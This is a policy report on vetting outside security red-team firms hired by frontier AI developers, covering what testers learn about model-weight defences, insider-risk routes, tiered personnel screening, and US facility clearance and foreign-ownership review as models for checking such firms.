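# Vetting Private Red-Team Personnel as an Insider Risk to AI Developers

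## What an outside red team learns about an AI developer

A red team is a group of people whom an organisation hires to attack its own systems, buildings or staff as a real adversary would. Companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models need to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. To find out, a developer may hire a specialist firm, often one staffed by people who once did this kind of work for a government. The test is useful only if the testers get close to what the developer most wants to protect. By the end they know where the weights are stored, how the company defends them and which defences failed. This knowledge makes the testers a security risk themselves, and vetting, the checks a developer makes on the firm and its people,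 is one way to reduce that risk.

In AI, "red teaming" more often means testing a model's answers than testing a company's security. People type prompts into a chatbot to see, for example, whether it will explain how to build a weapon, and they need little more than an account to do it. A security red team attacks the company that develops the model. Its members send an employee a fake login page, exploit a flaw in a server, or follow someone through a locked door, and in doing so they learn how to steal from the company.

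### Imitating a state

How good the red team has to be depends on which attacker the developer fears. In a study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, gave rough sizes for the categories in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, describes an OC5 attacker that has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, works for years, spends up to $1 billion and knows techniques years ahead of anything public.

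| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Outside testing in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None; the company reviews itself |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Review and attack by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; disloyal insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million for a syndicate | Elite outside team with design documents, code and employee credentials |
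| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | As SL3, by a team with a record against foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion | As SL4, plus a search for flaws that nobody has reported |

The more capable the attacker a developer is preparing for, the more it has to show its testers. At SL3, RAND would give testers the system's design and code, employee credentials so that they can act as a disloyal employee, and any other access they request that lets them test another part of the system. At SL4, testers must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Few people can earn that record outside government, which largely explains the demand for former intelligence operators. A developer's own staff seldom have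 much of this experience. In the same benchmark, RAND calls for just one person with hands-on experience of state-level attackers on an SL3 security team, and at least ten at SL4.

RAND's entries on red teams cover skill, funding and access, but not how a developer should check that the testers are trustworthy. The closest provision is a general rule that a supplier's security must match the developer's own if the supplier's staff could reach sensitive material.

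### Eight weeks inside

In a hypothetical engagement, a developer hires a security firm with 40 staff. The firm assigns six testers to spend eight weeks trying to reach the model weights as a state attacker would.

The six start by reading design documents and network maps, which show where each copy of the weights is stored, which networks connect to it and what software stands in between. If the developer follows RAND's advice and keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, the list of targets is short. The source code reveals details of the developer's security and also contains the techniques that make its models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks these techniques among the most valuable assets in the field. It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance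 about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A tester looking for a flaw in the training code may read some of these techniques.

The developer also gives the red team some employee accounts and perhaps a building pass. The testers collect more credentials themselves, from staff who fall for a fake login page or from passwords that an engineer left in a file. They learn which employees' accounts give access to which systems.

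Red teamers also learn about the developer's staff, as a spy would. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights, and no more than 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. These limits are sound practice, but a tester who identifies the 20 people has a list of whom to bribe or blackmail. Testers who try to break into the building learn how often the guards actually patrol, which may differ from the written policy.

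By the middle of the job, the team has found weaknesses such as software that nobody has updated, a misconfigured server, and a backup of the weights that a researcher meant to keep for a week and forgot. At the end, the testers and the defenders compare records, which helps the developer improve but also shows the testers which of their moves raised no alarm. The testers may also learn about decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. RAND suggests using decoys and keeping most employees from knowing which ones are in use, but a tester who has set one off knows about it.

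All of this goes into a final report, which more than six people handle. A manager at the firm approves it, a colleague checks it, and somebody runs the computers that store it. Between six and 40 outsiders know something about the developer's defences, and the developer may not know exactly how many.

A developer can follow RAND's rule that no third party ever gets access to the weights and still give away everything described above. The usual barriers to theft don't help much either. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the building, but that limit won't stop a finding that fits in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about research techniques, which leak through conversations and glimpsed screens.

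### What a spy would want most

A criminal gang would probably most want a red team's list of software flaws, but a leading state has less need of one. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris to expect China to hold dozens or hundreds of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, though he admitted he could not give a number. A stockpile of zero-days does not include a particular company's layout or its defenders' blind spots, which an attacker normally has to work out slowly from inside the network, risking discovery at every step.

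Knowing what the defenders miss would therefore probably save a state the most time, closely followed by having the map of routes to the weights. The SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, illustrates the value of going undetected. The attackers hid a backdoor in software updates that 18,000 organisations downloaded, and by the estimate Nevo cites, they went undetected for about 14 months. One kind of flaw would also rank near the top, namely a flaw in software that the developer wrote itself to guard the weights, because outsiders have had no copy to study.

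How long each item stays useful depends on how long the repair takes. Test credentials stop working when the developer cancels them, which can be the same day. A critical flaw in commercial software should last only days, since RAND's SL3 benchmark allows two days for updating personal devices and seven for production systems. In practice, updates can take much longer. The breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years. Guard routines and staff lists change over months. A blind spot may close in an afternoon with one new alarm rule, or stay open until the company buys a different monitoring system.

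Buildings, network layouts and hardware last for years. Thiergart and colleagues put facility construction and hardware procurement first in their draft because nobody can retrofit them at short notice. These lifetimes are estimated from repair times, not measured, but they suggest that much of the knowledge that would help a state most also stays accurate for a long time. Even if the developer fixed every bug in the final report, much of what the testers learned would still be accurate.

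### Evidence that spies target AI developers

In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information, including secrets about Google's AI chips, while quietly building a business in China. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith called the case a warning and asked what government and industry had changed because of it.

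Ding's conviction establishes that an insider at a leading AI company took secrets on a large scale, but he was an employee, so it doesn't show how often testers steal. A monitoring system has some chance of flagging an engineer who copies thousands of pages, because that is unusual for an engineer. A tester would be harder to catch in this respect, because collecting documents, trying other people's passwords and avoiding alarms are part of the job.

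The same committee heard from several former officials on July 21, 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the range of targets had widened and now especially included private companies. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI but, as Defense One noted, has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

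This testimony comes from former officials and concerns a general threat. None of it describes a spy recruiting a red-team tester. Feith came closest, by listing contractors among the areas where AI companies need defences and asking the government to help with vetting.

There is firmer precedent for states attacking targets through their suppliers. In the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant and attacked five vendors, according to press reports that RAND cites. A red-team firm is also a vendor, and it has already done reconnaissance on the developer that an attacker could use.

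### Four routes to harm

An insider is anyone with authorised access or privileged knowledge who could do harm, whether on purpose or because someone deceives, coerces or hacks them. A tester becomes an insider on opening the first design document and remains one after the contract ends, because cancelling an account does not erase what the tester remembers. The harm can happen in four ways, and vetting is much better suited to some than to others.

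A tester may sell what they learn, whether for money, out of a grievance or for a cause. Some may have been working for the buyer from the start, since RAND warns that capable states train people in advance and steer them into sensitive jobs. Vetting is most useful against this risk because it can turn up debts, a false work history, an undisclosed employer or an earlier breach of trust. But it only examines a person's past, and people with clean records can still sell secrets, as Peter Williams did when he was a defence-contractor executive and sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker. Thiergart and colleagues, who sort staff into five vetting tiers by access, concede that private companies may need government help to screen people against capable states.

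Someone may coerce the tester through relatives or with threats of violence, prosecution or exposure. Checks can find pressure points that already exist, such as heavy debts or family within reach of a hostile government, but not those an adversary creates afterwards. In RAND's description, the recruiter persuades the target to do something small and slightly improper, like copying one file, then reveals how serious it was and threatens to report it unless the target keeps cooperating.

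A tester may also do harm in good faith. A recruiter can hide who he is by posing as a client who wants an hour of paid advice, or as an ally in a cause the tester believes in. Vetting does little to prevent this, because the tester is honest and passes. Training helps more, as does an easy way to report odd approaches. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about research secrets rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the top state agencies.

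Finally, someone may hack the tester's laptop or the firm's server, however trustworthy the tester is. Attackers got into the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of records from the form used to apply for a security clearance, so the files that vetting produces can become a target. The protections against hacking are securing the firm's machines and keeping the developer's data off them.

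The risk of a leak depends on how many people have access as well as how trustworthy each one is. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of an AI company has 50 employees whom they could each be 98 percent sure would never steal the weights, and that even 50 such people would not be safe enough. The chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. For the six testers in the invented example, the same calculation gives an 11 percent chance that at least one leaks. If the findings circulate among all 40 people at the firm, the chance is 55 percent. The 2 percent doubt is an illustration, not a measured rate, and the calculation assumes that each person's conduct is independent of everyone else's, which fails if one hacked server exposes them all. As a rough comparison, if better vetting halved the doubt about each of the 40, the risk would fall from 55 percent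 to 33 percent, while restricting the findings to the six testers, with no better vetting, would reduce it to 11 percent.

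## Matching the depth of vetting to each tester's access

After a developer has cut the number of outsiders who see its weaknesses, it still has to decide how closely to check the ones who remain. Checking everyone as thoroughly as possible has drawbacks because interviews take time, good testers are scarce, and spies can steal the files that vetting produces. Security departments therefore usually set the depth of the checks before they look at the person, based on how much harm somebody in that job could do.

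The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists four factors for grading a position: its duties, the sensitivity of what the person can access, the authority that comes with the job, and the harm that a compromise could cause. Rank alone doesn't determine any of these, so a junior technician who runs the backups can receive a higher grade than a director who never opens them.

### Five levels of checks and duties

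The SL5 Standard, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues for defending AI developers against the most capable states, applies this method through five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. A developer would assign every position a level based on its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure, then review the levels each year and whenever a job's access changes. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the model weights. The draft calls SenL-5 a "clearance", but the company grants it, not a government.

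| Level | Checks before access | Duties the holder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Also notice of travel; acceptance that some actions need two people |
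| SenL-5 | As SenL-4 | Also special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86", copies the US government's questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. The original covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and finances. A company can ask similar questions but can check the answers only against sources it can legally use. All this is more a target than current practice. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5.

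The draft calls for rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring turns up a warning sign. Neither interval helps much with a red team, because an eight-week job ends long before the first recheck and the testers leave with knowledge that may stay accurate for years. A developer that wants to check them again later needs a contract that gives it that right. The draft also reserves restrictions after leaving for SenL-5, but every tester leaves when the job ends. A developer that borrows the scheme should probably extend those restrictions to any tester who sees the findings.

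The draft also lets people start work on provisional access while their checks continue, as long as the developer adds other safeguards. A month of provisional access is a small part of the total risk from an employee who stays five years, but it covers the first half of a tester's two-month engagement, when the team reads the design documents. Testers' checks therefore need to finish before the job starts.

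Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include many of the same measures in their RAND benchmarks for protecting research techniques, but a RAND level is not equivalent to the SenL with the same number. RAND's levels again correspond to attackers, and each one applies to everyone who works with a particular technique. A SenL describes one job, and a single company has people at all five.

RAND's measures begin at level 1 with confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover research techniques. Level 2 adds a formal exit procedure for both staff and contractors. Level 3 adds background screening for new hires in sensitive roles, spot checks, and software that learns each user's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. At level 4, people with access to the most sensitive techniques must disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion. Staff also need approval for foreign travel,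 and those with the most privileged access must take holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything odd. At level 5, some people may have to live on site.

Much of this suits employees better than testers. Software has little time to learn a tester's normal behaviour, and compulsory holidays make little sense on an eight-week job. An employer can watch its staff for years, but the developer watches a tester for two months and sees only what happens on its own systems and premises. The developer therefore has to rely more on checks made before the tester gets access.

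No one knows how well any of these checks catches spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on published literature and expert opinion, including a workshop with 20 participants. The experts disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures were worthwhile.

### How far private checks can go

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme, but they list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be adequate for SL5. In their March 2026 draft, they contemplate government help, which could come through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

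Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* on June 4, 2026. It now describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research and sets out two paths. In the first, a developer partners with a government, which investigates people and decides on their access under its existing powers. The Task Force expects this path to give the strongest assurance, but it requires the government's participation and possibly new law. In the second, the developer applies the five SenLs itself, preferably with some information from the government. The revised control no longer mentions the disclosure form, though the Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still lists verified interviews for the top two levels.

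RAND's top level also relies on government clearances "or equivalent verification" and restricts access to people within one country's clearance system. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this defence "still imperfect" against an agent planted by a state.

A developer that needs a red team this year can start only the second path on its own. On that path, a pass at SenL-4 means only that a private investigator found no reason to refuse access.

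### Why access to the weights is too narrow a test

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a chapter of a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Commission considers it relevant only to the limited number of providers with the most advanced models. Signatories agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" access to read or change unreleased weights, or to the systems that control that access. They also agree to get regular independent security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate, and to frequently red-team their network and physical access controls.

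The words "might reasonably obtain" matter for a red team because its job is to obtain access it does not start with. A developer could hardly exempt testers just because they have no access to the weights on the first day. But the clause does not specify how thorough the check must be, so a quick search of criminal records might satisfy it.

The clause also misses people who have no access to the weights but could give a spy all of the red team's findings. On a plain reading, it requires no background check for the person who writes up the results at the firm's office or the person who runs the firm's servers. The Code is stricter about outsiders who evaluate a model's behaviour, who must have appropriate information-security protocols and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The Code's provisions on security reviews and red-teaming set no such conditions.

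The SL5 draft comes closer to covering these people, because it grades access to security-critical infrastructure as well as to models. It also assigns levels to the staff of outside suppliers who build critical components. Applying those levels to red-team testers stretches the draft a little, since testers don't build anything, but the reason for grading them is the same. A tester's grade should depend mainly on how much of the team's findings they can see, how long those findings will stay accurate, and whether anyone would notice if the tester took them.

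### Grading the invented team

Suppose the six testers in the eight-week engagement are a team lead, four operators who do the hacking, and a social-engineering specialist who tries to trick staff by phone, by email and in person. Five more people at the firm are involved but do no testing: a report writer, a colleague who checks the report, a manager who approves it, an IT administrator and an account manager. Thiergart and colleagues leave the full definitions of the levels to a separate framework document, so the grades below illustrate the method and are not the Task Force's own.

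| Role | What the person ends up with | Level | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | Every finding as it comes in; the plan of attack | SenL-4 | SenL-5 if the test includes handling real weights |
| Operator | Test credentials; one part of the route | SenL-3 | SenL-4 if the team shares all its notes |
| Social-engineering specialist | Names, habits and weak points of staff | SenL-3 | SenL-4 if the targets include people who can copy the weights |
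| Report writer | All the findings, sorted by severity | SenL-4 | SenL-3 if the lead writes the part on routes to the weights |
| IT administrator | The power to read the firm's files on every client | SenL-4 | SenL-1 or 2 if the findings never reach the firm's servers |
| Account manager | Dates, contract terms, names of the team | SenL-2 | SenL-4 if the report passes through their inbox |

The report writer needs deeper vetting than the operator, who does the actual breaking in, because the writer learns more about the developer's weaknesses. An operator might spend three weeks getting from one employee's laptop to one server. That operator sees only one part of the route, leaves records on the developer's systems, and holds only temporary credentials. The writer has no account with the developer and may never have entered the building, but by the last week has read the work of all six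 testers and asked the lead which attacks nobody noticed. At RAND's top security level, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, so that a recruited insider can give away only part of the whole, whereas a report writer's job is to put the parts together.

The IT administrator may not know what the client does, but with full rights on the firm's server, they can read the testers' notes, the stored passwords and every draft of the report. They may also be able to delete the log entries that would show this access. The access lasts as long as the administrator's job, perhaps for years, and extends to the firm's other clients. A foreign intelligence service might have good reason to try harder to recruit the administrator than to recruit any of the testers.

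Keeping all the findings on the developer's own machines is a stronger safeguard than vetting the red-team firm's administrator. The administrator then has no findings to read, so a basic check is enough, and the findings stay protected if someone hacks the administrator's account.

A developer that looked only at system access would give the social-engineering specialist a low grade, since the specialist may never log in to anything. But this person learns who controls access to the weights, who is unhappy at work, and who will give a password to a confident stranger. If the targets include the few employees who can copy the weights, the grade should rise to SenL-4. The interview required at that grade is probably weaker evidence than usual, because the candidate is a professional at winning people's trust.

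An account manager who sees only the contract knows little about the defences. The test dates are still worth protecting, because defenders who know a test is under way might mistake a real intruder for the red team and ignore the alarm.

The operator's SenL-3 is the grade most likely to prove too low. If the team posts everything in one chat channel, each operator knows what the lead knows, and all of them belong at SenL-4. An operator could also gain a custodian's access during the test, for example by finding and opening the forgotten backup of the weights in week five. Under the draft, a move to a more sensitive role calls for new screening, which takes longer than an afternoon. The developer therefore has to decide before the test whether to vet operators for the most sensitive access they might gain or to make them stop short of the weights.

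### People missing from the list of testers

A developer that asks the firm who will carry out the test will get six names. By the grading above, five people belong at SenL-4: the lead, the writer, the colleague who checks the report, the manager who approves it and the administrator. Only the lead is among the six, so the developer could vet every named tester thoroughly and still miss four of the five people who can reach all the findings. It would do better to ask who can open the files, including anyone who maintains the firm's backups.

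Standard contract terms can leave the same gap. The SL5 draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. One control, reproduced in NIST Mapper's *External Personnel Security*, requires outside providers to tell the client when staff leave or change jobs, but only if those staff hold the client's credentials or badges or have privileges on its systems. The report writer and the IT administrator have none of these, so the firm could replace both without telling the developer. The contract should extend this requirement to anyone with access to the findings.

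Substitutes are easy to overlook when planning vetting because they join at short notice. If an operator falls ill in week three and the firm offers a colleague who can start the next morning, the developer must either lose days of an expensive test or let in someone nobody has checked. Vetting eight people for a six-person team avoids this choice but requires two extra sets of checks.

The firm may also use subcontractors, such as a lock-picking specialist for one night or a hosting company for the fake login pages. The hosting company may store passwords the developer's staff enter. Thiergart and colleagues would have suppliers pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and would have the developer look into suppliers four or five steps removed. On a job this small, a simpler rule is that the developer must approve by name anyone outside the firm before they work on it. The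 developer also needs a complete list of the people involved, which the firm must update before each change takes effect.

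## Checking the firm: ownership, facility clearance and accreditation

The people on the developer's list all work for the red-team firm or its suppliers. The list may not include the firm's owners, lenders and directors, some of whom could order an employee to hand over a client's file or could replace a manager who refused. Checking the company first makes sense because the developer needn't interview anyone if the firm's ownership rules it out.

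The US government has the same problem with its contractors and handles it through the facility clearance, a decision that a company is eligible for access to classified information. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, interviewed and surveyed defence companies for its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) and found that newcomers confused the clearance with approval of a secure room. The clearance covers the company as an organisation, and some cleared companies have no secure room.

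### How a US company gets cleared

Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company, and can do so as early as the bidding stage if bidders have to see classified material.

The company must then show that it needs classified information for a genuine US or foreign government purpose. According to MITRE, the usual evidence is a form called the DD-254, which lists what information the contractor will see and how the contractor must protect it. The company must also be organised under US law, located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest and lawful business.

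Next, the government investigates the people in charge. The senior manager, the facility security officer and the official who runs the company's insider threat programme all need personal clearances. The last two must be US citizens and employees. Under another section of the eCFR, the security officials need clearance at the same level as the company's. In a small firm, one person may hold more than one of these posts.

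The company also fills in a form about its foreign owners, lenders, customers and managers. The responsible agency, which for defence work is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), decides whether those ties are acceptable. It can grant an interim clearance while the investigation continues. A final clearance lasts until the agency ends it, which it may do once the company no longer needs classified information.

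### Why a private test does not qualify

An AI developer's network maps may be very valuable to a spy, but they aren't classified unless the government has classified them. A firm that wants to test a private developer's defences therefore has no need for classified access that the government would recognise, and the developer can't sponsor the firm for a facility clearance just because it wants a cleared supplier.

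The one partial exception is a developer that is itself a cleared contractor. It could sponsor a red team that needs classified information for a government contract, such as a test of a model running on a classified network. The clearance would depend on the government work, and the agency could end it when that work ended.

Companies that do want government work often struggle to get a facility clearance (FCL) too. One told MITRE, "Can't bid without FCL; can't get FCL without award". The Pentagon has a programme that lets experts from uncleared companies join classified conversations, but only up to the Secret level, and none of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. A new red-team firm may therefore lack a clearance simply because nobody has sponsored it, so a developer shouldn't infer much from the lack of one.

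### What a clearance shows about a client's data

A firm's facility clearance is useful information for a developer because it means government officials have examined the firm's ownership and investigated its top managers, using records and powers that a private client doesn't have.

The developer learns much less from a facility clearance about where its own data would go. Under the eCFR rule, eligibility to see classified information is separate from approval to store it. A cleared firm may do all its classified work at government sites, so officials may never have approved its own office for storage. Even if the firm has approved storage, the approval is for classified material, and the developer's report will probably sit on the firm's ordinary server.

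The rule also does not require any of the three cleared managers to know about cybersecurity. A company needs an information system security manager only if it processes classified information on its own systems, but MITRE recommended making that person a fourth required manager at every cleared company. A red-team firm employs hackers to break into clients' networks, but they may not look after the firm's own.

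A developer should also ask what kind of clearance the firm has, because it may be interim or limited to a single contract. It may also be "invalidated", which bars the firm from new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the government customer agrees. The agency confirms a limited clearance only to the government customer that requested it, so a private client would have to rely on the firm's documents.

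Cleared companies may not use their clearance to advertise or promote themselves, although they can mention it in job advertisements that require cleared staff. A firm can reasonably answer a client's question about its clearance status. But if its sales brochure prominently advertises the clearance, the developer might wonder how carefully the firm follows other rules.

### How foreign influence counts

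The ownership review checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the eCFR definition, a US company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. This applies even if the foreign interest has not used that power.

Companies disclose their foreign ties on the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), usually called the SF-328. In *FOCI and the SF-328*, a post on a job board for cleared staff, Jones describes a February 2026 revision that still has nine questions and the same thresholds for shares and revenue.

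The firm must report any foreign person who directly or indirectly owns 5 percent or more of any class of its shares. Suppose the 40-person firm from the earlier example has sold 30 percent of its shares to an American investment fund. If a foreign investor owns 20 percent of the fund but doesn't control it, that investor indirectly owns 6 percent of the firm, which is enough to report. If the investor controls the fund, the fund counts as a foreign person and its whole 30 percent stake counts as foreign-owned. The firm must also report any stake of 10 percent or more that it holds in a foreign company.

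The firm must report even one foreign director or manager, and any foreign person who can appoint or remove directors, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. It must also report managers who work or consult for foreign organisations. This requirement could easily apply to a former intelligence officer who runs a red-team firm and also advises a company abroad.

Debt has no minimum either, and a loan from an American lender counts if a foreign person owns or controls the lender. The loan's terms matter more than its size. The firm has to disclose what it has pledged as security, whether the lender can convert the debt into shares, and whether any clause would let an outsider take over operations. A lender with such rights might gain control of the firm if it misses a single payment, even if the lender previously owned no part of it.

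For revenue, the thresholds are 5 percent from a single foreign source and 15 percent from all foreign sources. A firm that earns $10 million a year would answer "yes" if it had a $600,000 contract with one overseas bank. The worry is that a customer the firm depends on can ask for favours. The remaining questions cover other contracts with foreign persons, including suppliers of IT, accounting and legal services, and any other way a foreigner might influence the company.

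A "yes" does not disqualify the company. Under the eCFR rule the agency weighs everything together, including:

- any record of espionage against US targets
- whether the company has transferred technology without permission
- how sensitive the information is
- whether the foreign holding is a majority or a minority
- whether a foreign government is behind it
- what security agreements the two countries have.

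### Remedies, from a board resolution to a voting trust

If the problem is a loan or a customer, the company may be able to renegotiate or repay the loan, find other customers, or separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of the company. Foreign shareholdings require more formal arrangements.

| Remedy | Foreign owner's position | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Has no right to a board seat and too few votes to win one | The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can be kept away from classified information, and confirms this every year |
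| Security control agreement | Is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; the company follows agreed security procedures, and access to Top Secret material normally needs a further government decision |
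| Proxy agreement | Keeps its shares but gives up the votes | Cleared US citizens vote the shares and run the company independently |
| Voting trust | Gives up legal title to its shares as well | Cleared US citizens hold the shares as trustees and run the company independently |

Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner may keep a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling or merging the company. The outsiders who take over the votes must live in the United States and have no earlier connection with the company or the owner. Every arrangement in the table except the board resolution requires a board security committee and a government review at least once a year.

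These remedies protect classified information and contracts. A firm could comply fully with its board resolution and still let a foreign shareholder read a report on an AI developer's defences, because that report isn't classified. A proxy agreement should reassure a private client more, since it removes the owner from the daily running of the whole company. In either case, the contract should specifically bar the firm's owners and affiliates from the developer's data.

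### How long the review takes

MITRE collected its data between July and November 2025 from 105 organisations, 65 of them defence contractors. It heard about foreign ownership from 21 companies and individuals with experience of the process.

The government estimates that the SF-328 takes 100 minutes to complete. MITRE's respondents reported times from 3 to 300 hours, with an average of 138. Approval took an average of 40 weeks from submission, five times as long as the eight-week red-team job. Three interviewees reported about two years, and said the agency didn't ask their companies for more information until a year after they had submitted the form. The full clearance could take up to three years for a company that was new to the system and had foreign ownership.

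Both sides contributed to the delays. Government interviewees said that more than half of companies' initial clearance packages had errors or gaps, and the companies did not dispute this. The companies complained that DCSA pointed out mistakes a few at a time, so each correction led to another round. They also struggled to get information from venture capital funds, which don't like to name their investors.

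These averages come from a small group, and MITRE deliberately focused on industry's perspective, so they could be far from what the typical company experiences. Still, a developer that needs a test this year can't count on a new clearance coming through in time, even if a sponsor comes forward immediately.

Delay also makes existing clearances less informative. When a cleared company reports a change, such as a new owner or director, the government's online system stops it from reporting anything else until officials approve the first change. Approval can take from a few days to more than a year, and some companies hold changes back so that they can submit them together. In 2021, DCSA cancelled its guidance on which changes to report, and it had not replaced that guidance when MITRE wrote. A company's current owners may therefore differ from those the government reviewed. A developer should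 ask when the last review took place and what has changed since.

It is also unclear how well the remedies work. MITRE found that nobody had used DCSA's data to study their effectiveness comprehensively, and recommended that the Pentagon pay for such a study. One expert estimates that about 3 percent of the roughly 10,000 cleared companies operate under a FOCI remedy, which should provide around 300 cases to examine.

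### When no government has reviewed the firm

A developer can carry out a smaller review itself, and a two-page questionnaire would give it most of what it needs. It shouldn't begin by asking for the firm's SF-328, which may contain details of investors, finances and customers that the firm has good reason to protect. Subcontractors told MITRE that they disliked giving the form to larger contractors, and MITRE recommended that companies send it only to DCSA.

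The 5 percent threshold works well for disclosure but would be harsh as a reason for rejection, especially for a young company with several investors. US export-control rules use higher thresholds. eCFR's *Foreign ownership and foreign control* defines foreign ownership as more than 50 percent of the voting shares, and the presumption of foreign control starts at 25 percent. A developer could ask about every holding above 5 percent and examine much more closely any above 25 percent, or any smaller one that carries a board seat, a veto or a right to see company records.

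The firm can support its answers with lists of its shareholders and directors, and the sections of its loan agreements on default and conversion into shares. It can give revenue percentages by country without naming its other clients. If a venture fund refuses to identify its investors, the developer can ask the fund to confirm in writing what rights those investors have. Several people told MITRE that passive investors with no say in a company pose little risk. That seems reasonable, although many of the people who said so worked for companies that would benefit from a shorter form.

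Knowingly lying on the government's form is a federal crime. That law doesn't cover a private questionnaire, so the developer should write the answers into the contract as warranties, with a right to cancel and claim damages if they prove false.

The contract can also borrow from the government's remedies. The firm's board could resolve that no shareholder or parent company will see the developer's data. The firm could also keep its email and file storage separate from its parent's, as the government requires of companies under the stricter arrangements. Cleared companies must tell the government when they begin talks to sell to a foreign buyer, and a developer should ask for the same notice of a sale to anyone. That duty needs to continue after the test, because someone who buys the firm a year later still acquires any records it has kept and employs people who remember other details.

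Checking a firm this way takes time, and a developer under pressure to start a test may be tempted to skip it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers keep lists of qualified suppliers and reassess them continuously. A developer could vet two or three red-team firms during a quiet month and choose among them later.

Governments could take over some of the work. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in seven US compliance systems, suggested giving AI developers more access to the government's penetration testers and vetting programmes. A developer that used government testers would not have to review a private firm's investors. The suggestion is part of a voluntary approach, which the study rated lowest of its four options for the level of security it would achieve.

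### Firms from allied countries

A red-team company based in London cannot hold a US facility clearance, because the rule requires the company to be organised and located in the United States. An American subsidiary might get one if it accepts measures to mitigate its foreign ownership. A developer that insists on a US clearance therefore excludes most firms from allied countries without assessing their work, including some whose staff have spent their careers facing the same adversaries.

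The American rules make some allowance for allied owners. Reviewers consider security agreements between governments. In exceptional cases, a company can receive a limited clearance with managers who are citizens of the owner's country, if that country has an agreement with the United States and gives assurances about those managers. Companies see less flexibility in practice. One interviewee told MITRE that "FOCI policy treats allies as adversaries", and MITRE proposed studying a separate path for companies with trusted allied owners.

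MITRE also objected to forms that ask only whether a company is foreign-owned. It suggested three possible answers: no foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI); FOCI with an approved remedy; and FOCI without one. A developer can use the same three answers, with its own contract terms as the remedy when no government has approved one.

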